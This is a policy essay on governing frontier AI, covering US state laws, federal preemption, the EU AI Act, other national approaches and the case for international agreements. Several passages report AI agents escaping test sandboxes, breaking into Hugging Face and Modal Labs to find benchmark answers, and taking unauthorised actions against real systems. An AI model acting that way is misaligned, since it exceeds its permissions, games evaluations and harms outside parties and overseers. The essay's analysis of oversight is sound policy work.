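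A more serious problem, at least for now, is that states may lack the expertise to check what companies tell them. Expertise is expensive. The agency responsible for California's auditor registry expected an earlier version of AB 1405 to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that OpenAI supplied the credits free and that METR's analysis relied on a model from the same family as one in the attack. Illinois avoids much of the expense by making developers pay for their audits, but the auditors still depend on developers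 for access and tools.

State laws also reach conduct elsewhere, so they can be challenged under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, even where Congress has passed no law. A court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that large effects outside a state are enough to invalidate a law.

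That decision probably helps the frontier laws, which treat local and out-of-state developers alike. California's law is the safest from challenge because so many of the companies are there. Illinois's is more open to challenge because none of the five largest developers has its headquarters in the state, and an audit would mostly examine work done elsewhere. The state could answer that a dangerous model threatens its residents wherever the developer trained it.

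Finally, Schruers warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. A small company might, but a frontier developer would gain little by moving out of California, because SB 53's definition of a developer doesn't depend on where the company is located, and New York and Illinois impose similar duties. Giving up customers in all three states would cost far more than publishing a framework. The threat to withdraw would be more credible against a small state, or against a rule that delayed a release for months.

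### The dispute over federal preemption

Congress can end most of these arguments by passing a law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a very broad ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy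 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these steps and the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and the group says the same of the FTC. Butler is surely right about the president. A president can order federal officials to sue, but a judge still needs a federal statute or the Constitution to strike down a state law.

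Pressure has worked better than legal argument against state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then failed after clearing a House committee without dissent. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

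Meanwhile two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, were looking for a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers their first attempt, a June proposal. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia had said of such a provision in December. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

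Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, which changed the prospects for preemption. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would revise the bill's preemption clause to override only state laws less protective than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

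A federal minimum that states can exceed suits frontier safety fairly well, since most extra precautions in one state also protect people in the others. But somebody has to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer may depend on whether they compare whole laws or single provisions. Illinois requires audits, for example, while California lets employees sue over retaliation. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which they wanted Congress to prevent.

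At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no statute displacing the state frontier AI laws. California's was in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect within a month. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump could veto a federal floor, and Democrats alone are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

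## Rules made by nations and the European Union

National governments have powers over companies that no other level of government can fully match. They can order a frontier developer to hand over documents, send inspectors into its offices, fine it and prosecute its executives.

Governments also hold classified information that some safety tests require, such as tests of whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that the head of the US National Security Agency had confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A private evaluator could not have found that out. Developers also have secrets to protect, chiefly their models' weights, and Belfield expects that they may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to keep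 out foreign spies. He reports that in 2024 no developer had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs.

Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so two governments can use these powers over almost all frontier AI development. Either government can pass a law without another country's consent, but it can also drop a rule the same way. In 2024 Belfield treated President Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers report large training runs, as one of the foundations for future regulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

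### Private governance at home

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy researcher Dean Ball argues that the United States should focus on domestic rules. He thinks relations with China are too hostile for a global system, and that policing how every country uses AI might require worldwide surveillance. He doesn't oppose diplomacy, but he expects only limited opportunities for it. He argues that the United States will be better able to use them if it already has working rules that other countries can copy.

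Ball doesn't want a central regulator, though. He worries that frontier companies might capture it, and worries more that it would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies one place to lobby for limits on products that compete with them. He also expects Congress to underfund a regulator, as he says it has underfunded the agency that enforces chip export controls.

Under his alternative, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could opt out or choose one body, which would audit it every year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. This protection wouldn't cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an escape during testing. To discourage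 developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose protection.

That threat may be hard to carry out. There are so few large developers that one body might certify most of them, and the commission would hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits because of one company's failure. A reckless company that isn't worried about being sued could stay out of the scheme. People harmed by a certified developer's customers would also lose a way to get compensation from the developer, although Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms. He accepts that the private bodies would struggle to stay independent, because much of the expertise they need is in the industry, and he proposes making their staff sell any shares in AI companies.

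Legislators may also be unwilling to offer the reward. California removed a weaker legal protection from SB 813 before passing it. Without a benefit of this kind, developers have little reason to volunteer.

Miotti disagrees with Ball about how far domestic rules can go. He wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, because one careful company or country can't stop another from rushing ahead. But he would have the United States start with a ban at home, and he concedes that the US government has little interest in international cooperation. He and Ball would therefore both start with domestic rules, though they want very different ones.

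### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the world's most detailed binding rules for frontier developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, although the Act exempts some open-source models that don't carry "systemic risk". If a model does carry systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave).

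The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models as having systemic risk. A provider that publishes such a model's weights under an open licence still has the systemic-risk duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

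The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but that regulators would presume compliance only if providers followed a harmonised European standard. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

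The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027 or later. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

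The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents some of the providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to the same maximum rate.

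On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall view. They wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, and had learnt of some from the press. She also said the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing, and a legal duty to report can't produce information that a company doesn't have.

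Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. Schwab and colleagues, however, think that even the EU's rules do not go as far as requiring a third party. If they are right, the Commission needs to be able to test models itself. It is building secure test environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November, Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step, so nobody yet knows how the Commission would use its strongest powers against a large American company.

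### The United States

The US government has relied on voluntary reviews and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. Miotti recounts that Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks, and that President Trump responded with an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of models before deployment. Anthropic then released a scaled-back version, Fable 5. The administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had to disable both.

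This was far more drastic than anything the EU has done against a frontier model. It shows how quickly a national government can act when it already has the legal power. But export controls are a crude safety tool because they restrict access by nationality. An American criminal can do as much damage with a model as a foreign criminal, while a hospital in Kenya that uses the model to find security flaws in its own network loses access. The action also set no general test that the next developer could prepare for. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models.

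On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures resemble some duties in state laws, but the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had proposed a binding alternative. Their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A violation that lasted a year could cost a company about $91 million. At the start of December, federal law still didn't require developers to submit models for safety testing before release.

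### China and the United Kingdom

China's main binding rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, who can order it to suspend the service. Much of the law is about content, which must, for example, uphold "core socialist values". The Measures exempt research and development that doesn't reach the public, set no compute threshold and don't cover loss of control.

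Chinese officials do discuss frontier risks elsewhere. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, covers both loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help make weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. Chinese companies may well treat official guidance as an order, so the framework's practical effect could be larger than its legal status suggests, though this is hard to judge from outside.

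Britain has a respected testing body but no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests what models can do and how well their safeguards work. It also runs "human uplift" tests, which measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the institute's published approach and the EU's code of practice include such tests. Across ten evaluation runs in 2026, the institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

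The institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and it can't order a company to change or withhold one. This lack of power may help in some ways, since companies might share more with a body that can't punish them. Ball makes a similar argument for private bodies. But a company can also stop cooperating when the results become inconvenient. Parliament could give the institute power over at least one leading developer, London-based Google DeepMind.

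| | Main legal tool | Before release | If a model proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Provider must evaluate systemic risks; no licence needed | Commission can demand changes, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines |
| United States (federal) | Export controls; no general AI safety law | Voluntary government review | Government can bar foreign users |
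| China | Rules for services offered to the public | Security assessment and registration for some services | Authorities can suspend the service |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | Voluntary testing by the institute | Institute can publish findings and advise |

### What twenty other jurisdictions have done

Schwab and colleagues studied "middle powers", their term for places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use AI. Their sample contains nineteen jurisdictions, from France, Japan and Britain to Kenya and Peru, plus the EU. Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they found no rule, and outside experts checked the results.

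The 101 relevant documents found across the twenty jurisdictions contained 382 provisions. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 85 provisions, or 22%, were legally binding. The EU had 26 of those, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. Britain's twelve are all in its online safety and criminal laws, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

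The gap was widest for evaluations. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or checking AI, six were binding and only two applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's summary mentions only the EU provision, which doesn't match its detailed findings.) Ninety of the 136 allowed or required companies and agencies to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had a body for testing AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found.

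Rules on incident reporting were weaker still. The researchers found 27 provisions, 19 of which set no penalty for failing to report. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule in force that required providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

The European Union and South Korea, the two places with binding duties for developers, apply them to different sets of developers. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model must also be at the state of the art and pose a severe risk. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore have systemic-risk duties in the European Union but no equivalent duties in South Korea.

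The EU probably looks somewhat better in this study than it should, because the researchers built their categories partly from EU law, as they acknowledge. Their sample was also not random, and it excluded defence and national security. The counts cover what is written in the documents, which can differ from what companies do. For example, a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Still, the counts are good evidence that most of these governments have so far chosen to watch frontier developers rather than give them orders.

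### When a European rule becomes a global one

If the Brussels effect works for AI, companies would apply the EU's law everywhere, and the EU might not need other countries to copy it. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether it will. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can split their compliance. The EU's data protection law made them rebuild their databases, and keeping a second, weaker system elsewhere made no sense. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

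Whether a company applies an EU rule worldwide depends on which option loses it the least money. Suppose a company earns €5 billion from European customers, and complying with a rule would cost it €1 billion if it changed its AI model everywhere or €2 billion if it made a separate version for Europe. It would change the model everywhere. If the change also made the model less useful to customers elsewhere, raising the cost of the worldwide option to €3 billion, the company would make a separate European version. It would leave Europe only if both options cost more than the €5 billion it earns there.

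Some safety rules will therefore spread further than others. Protecting a model's weights from theft is hard to limit to one region, since a thief needs only one copy. Removing dangerous biological data from the training set also changes the model for everyone, unless the company pays for a second training run. But a developer can fairly cheaply make a filter that refuses certain requests only from European users.

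By the same calculation, the Brussels effect fails if a company has no plans to sell a model in Europe, because V is zero and the threat of losing the European market gives the company no reason to comply. The AI Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction) exclude models used purely for a company's internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use a powerful model for its own research, perhaps for a long time, with few duties to the EU. If the model's agents then attacked a European company, the exclusion would stop applying because people's rights would be affected, but the damage would already have happened.

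cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen has said a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. That is sensible advice about sales, but a withheld model can still be stolen, as Anthropic's Mythos could have been. Strict rules could also leave Europeans worse off if developers keep models out of the EU, because attackers elsewhere might use those models against European hospitals and banks, whose security staff couldn't use them for defence.

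### What national law cannot do

As in the earlier model of safety effort, national governments have little reason to consider harm to people elsewhere, because they answer to their own residents. If an American model were delayed, the United States would bear much of the loss, in revenue and perhaps in military advantage, while people everywhere would share the benefit, including Kenyans, who have no vote in the decision. The EU represents about 450 million people, far more than any one member state, but most of the people at risk live outside it.

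A country can also do little to restrain a rival. If Congress made every American developer stop training larger models, Alibaba could carry on. The United States can slow Chinese companies down by restricting chip exports, but Ball's account shows how hard it is to keep such controls narrow. The Biden administration began by restricting a short list of products for China. Within about two years, smuggling and other workarounds had led it to propose rules on exports of advanced chips and models to the whole world. Ball thinks the controls worked reasonably well but also pushed China to build its own chip industry, and he notes that even leading supporters don't expect them to keep China from training frontier models. Because a country has so little control over its rivals, fear of falling behind them becomes an argument against strict rules at home.

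Finally, national inspectors have no authority abroad. Belfield proposes that the largest data centres send regular usage reports to auditors, who could also check random chips for undeclared training runs and eventually inspect the buildings. A government can order all this on its own territory. The United States could extend the reporting to data centres that American companies own abroad, which would cover much of the world's computing power but not China's own data centres. The EU can fine OpenAI for a misleading answer and demand access to a model that OpenAI sells in Europe, but it has no right to send an inspector into a data centre in Texas. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

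## The argument for international rules and the objections to it

The argument for a binding international agreement starts from these limits on national power. It has four premises:

1. The gravest harms from frontier AI cross borders.
2. A state that restrains its developers alone bears a cost and may gain little safety.
3. No state can bind the others by domestic law.
4. States could make an agreement and keep it.

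The conclusion is that states should negotiate binding rules on those harms, but not on local matters like biased hiring tools. Some critics reject at least one of the four premises. Others accept all four but oppose an agreement because they think it would do more harm than it prevented.

### Do the gravest harms cross borders?

The Toda Peace Institute points out that a biological weapon made with a model's help would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances. This is hard to dispute for a pathogen but more contentious for loss of control, and two incidents in 2026 are relevant to the latter.

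In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced refusals, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents can exploit real software flaws. According to OpenAI's account, in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents found an unknown flaw in a server meant to isolate them and reached a machine with internet access. They concluded that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might have the benchmark's solutions, and broke in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. According to Common Dreams, the attack lasted for days and nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

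The break-in is good evidence that agents can escape a test and attack outsiders whom nobody told them to attack. It's weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. It also provides little evidence about cross-border risk, since both victims are American companies. The other incident did cross a border, when an American company's agent opened files on an Australian government portal. Australia had no power to inspect the company's safeguards beforehand, but opening files is far less serious than a catastrophe.

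Predicting a catastrophe from these incidents requires assuming that future agents will be much more capable and no better behaved. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. Amodei may know more than outsiders about what the next models can do, but his prediction and Hinton's are both forecasts, and their numbers don't come from counting past cases.

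The premise is only that a catastrophe, if one happened, would spread beyond the country where it began, so it doesn't depend on those estimates. Agents that can break into one company over the internet can try the same on a company abroad. The likelihood of a catastrophe matters more for deciding how much to give up to prevent it.

### What a state loses by restraining its developers alone

Employees of frontier companies made the second premise the centre of a public statement in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories in an early version, warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control them. It adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, is quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI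 progress* as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

States deciding whether to restrain their AI developers or race face a prisoner's dilemma, which is also what Axios calls the companies' position. In an illustrative game between two states, each gets 3 points if both restrain their developers and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, because 4 points is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both states therefore race and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3.

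Now suppose that racing endangers both states, including the winner. The expected loss to each is 1.5 if one state races and 2.25 if both do.

| Choices | Payoffs with no shared danger | Payoffs with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −1.5 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −1.25 each |

Restraint is now the better response to restraint (3 against 2.5), but racing is still the better response to racing (−1.25 against −1.5). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, it should restrain if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one in three.

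In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains 1 by cheating even when it is certain that the other is complying, so an agreement needs a penalty greater than 1. In the version with the shared danger, neither state wants to cheat if the other complies, so an agreement mainly has to assure each state that the other is complying. That depends on whether anyone could detect cheating.

A large enough danger would not by itself stop states from racing, though people who fear extinction sometimes talk as if it would. If the loss were 100 whether one state raced or both did, mutual racing would still be stable, because a state that held back would suffer the same disaster and also lose the race. But restraint would require much less trust, since each state should hold back if it saw even slightly more than a 1% chance that the other would.

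Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If one of them thinks that racing alone carries an expected loss of only 0.5, it expects 3.5 from racing and 3 from restraint, so it races, and the other state's best reply is to race too. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania finds it odd that China, which is willing to suppress potential harms as minor as smoking in a video game trailer, isn't already slowing AI research. China's leaders may not see the danger, or they may see it but fear falling behind, and their behaviour so far fits either explanation.

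#### Could the United States slow down without an agreement?

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American restraint would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. If this reduced the danger from China racing from 1.5 to 1.2, the United States would get −1.2 by holding back alone, slightly better than the −1.25 from racing. Restraint would then be its best choice whatever China did.

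How much China depends on American work is uncertain, and the proposals are tentative because the group spent less than a week on them. Still, the argument shows that a leading state can gain something by acting first, so the premise is too pessimistic if it denies this. Lifland and colleagues would start with American rules and try to extend them abroad, rather than treat them as a replacement for an agreement.

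Others think a leading state should rely on staying ahead. In a set of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic favours tighter export controls, action against Chinese distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It expects that democracies would then set the rules and that safety talks with China would be most likely to succeed. A country with a secure lead could give up some of that lead to take more precautions.

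This strategy depends on the lead lasting. Ball considers it inevitable that China will eventually have its own chip industry, after which export controls will no longer work as a tool of foreign policy. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, for how long, and how China would react to overwhelming American dominance. A lead also doesn't protect against the leader's own mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from one of the leading American companies. Staying ahead makes people safer only if the leader uses the time to improve safety, and competition between American companies makes that unlikely without domestic rules.

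### Can one state's law be enough?

The American government has come close to regulating frontier AI for everyone, because its decisions have determined which models people in countries such as Kenya and Australia could use. Its export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials found that it had similar capabilities.

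But those decisions bound American companies, not Alibaba or the Chinese government. Pressure through chips or market access may sometimes work as well as law, but one country can rarely apply it alone. American chip controls depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so even this main substitute for an agreement requires several governments to cooperate.

### Could states make an agreement and keep it?

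This premise is the least certain, though it has some precedent. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, which The Korea Times offers as a model for cooperation on loss of control. That promise was easy to make because neither government had much to gain from handing over those decisions. Agreeing to delay a profitable and militarily useful model would mean giving up far more.

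In Persuasion, Miotti argues that people also thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless, yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That record supports his case less than it seems to, because its first 23 years came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and deterrence may explain much of the rest. The treaty also left five states with their weapons, and others have built them since. It shows that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but a ban on superintelligence would have to work better if, as Miotti thinks, one violation could be fatal.

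Miotti also argues that the narrow chip supply chain and the size of the data centres would make a ban enforceable. He notes that the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue instead that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. They are right about AI in general, since anyone can run a small model on a laptop, but for frontier training, Belfield's count of manufacturers supports Miotti.

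Roberts and colleagues are more persuasive on politics. They divide the obstacles into two kinds. The first is that states compete over AI, distrust one another and have no authority above them to enforce a bargain. The second is that the institutions that might help are too numerous, have overlapping mandates and have adapted slowly to a world with many more independent states. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the tools for carrying it out, and the others faced no consequences.

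In 2024 Roberts and colleagues also saw no consensus on existential risk from AI like the one that helped nuclear diplomacy. Industry opinion has changed a lot since then, but governments have moved less, even though the United States and China have begun to discuss AI incidents. Romero quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the American calls to slow down as an attempt to curb China's development through "regulatory monopolies".

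Amodei's terms give China some reason for suspicion. He writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs restrictions on sending advanced chips to China. A government that expects to stay behind under an agreement has little reason to sign it, unless it fears the shared danger more than coming second. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, suggests that both sides could more easily agree on what they stand to lose than on what each might gain, which is roughly what the second version of the game implies.

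None of this proves that an agreement is impossible. The employees' statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, without claiming that an agreement is ready. The signatories disagree about whether anyone should use those tools. Danny Sawyer of Google said that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

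### Would an agreement do more harm than good?

Suppose states could keep an agreement. Critics still have three reasons to worry about it.

One objection is that international rules could concentrate power. Ball questions whether any group should have absolute control over something as powerful as AI, and a body that could stop training runs worldwide would hold a large part of that control. Companies would try to influence it. Roberts and colleagues think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would be easier to capture than the original, because technology companies have so much money at stake. A limit on the pace of development might also preserve the current ranking, with five American companies at the top.

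In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related complaint about Amodei, whose company is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. His complaint is a reason not to let companies set the pace, and if anything it supports letting governments do so. The worry that a powerful international body could abuse its powers is harder to answer. Governments could reduce that risk by giving the body narrow powers and leaving licensing and penalties to nations, but a body that weak may be unable to stop a violation. Without an agreement, power would remain concentrated in the few companies and two governments that already have most of it.

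Another worry is that early rules lock in mistakes. Ball notes that many compute thresholds date from before "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to post-training, and so would have missed models plainly at the frontier. He also estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain each year, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, which is below even the European Union's threshold. A legislature can correct an outdated threshold fairly quickly, but dozens of states with different interests might take years to agree on a new one.

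Ball's remedy is to regulate companies rather than individual models. That would help with outdated thresholds, though a regulator would still have to decide which companies count. Waiting also risks lock-in, because the chance to monitor development may not last. Miotti fears that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips could let someone build superintelligence with resources too modest to detect. Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models could barely act as agents and developers would have learned little from the extra time, but he now considers current models a rich source of evidence about how AI goes wrong. The objection was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is today, at least against general duties to test and report. It is still a good reason not to put a fixed FLOP figure in a text that is hard to amend.

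The remaining objection is that international rules could be unfair to countries that don't build frontier models. If the United States, China and the European Union wrote the rules, other countries would live with the consequences, including later access to any new medicines or cheaper services that AI made possible. The Toda Peace Institute criticises Amodei's plan for this reason, arguing that coordination among democracies excludes much of the world and that such a system will struggle with verification and legitimacy.

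Countries that don't develop frontier models are also badly placed without an agreement. The American restrictions of 2026 cut off foreign users, and no treaty gave their governments a right to be consulted. A binding treaty could promise these countries access and a vote. But each promise gives the countries with the most advanced models another reason to stay out, so a fairer treaty may well take longer to agree.

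### Prohibition, pacing or overlapping institutions

Supporters of international action disagree about what form it should take. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence, arguing that nobody knows how to control such a system and that research on the problem is falling behind. Countries that joined the ban would stop development at home and use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence. He urges countries not to wait for "another warning shot".

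A ban on superintelligence has unusually broad support. In 2025 Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both called for one. The Center for AI Safety reports more than 50,000 signatures on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Common Dreams. But a ban needs a clear line. Their bill would cover systems that "could exceed human cognitive abilities", and current models already outperform most people at some tasks. Since nobody can measure a model's abilities before training, a safe ban would have to stop developers well short of superintelligence, which would also block some harmless progress.

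Amodei wants to slow development rather than stop it. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

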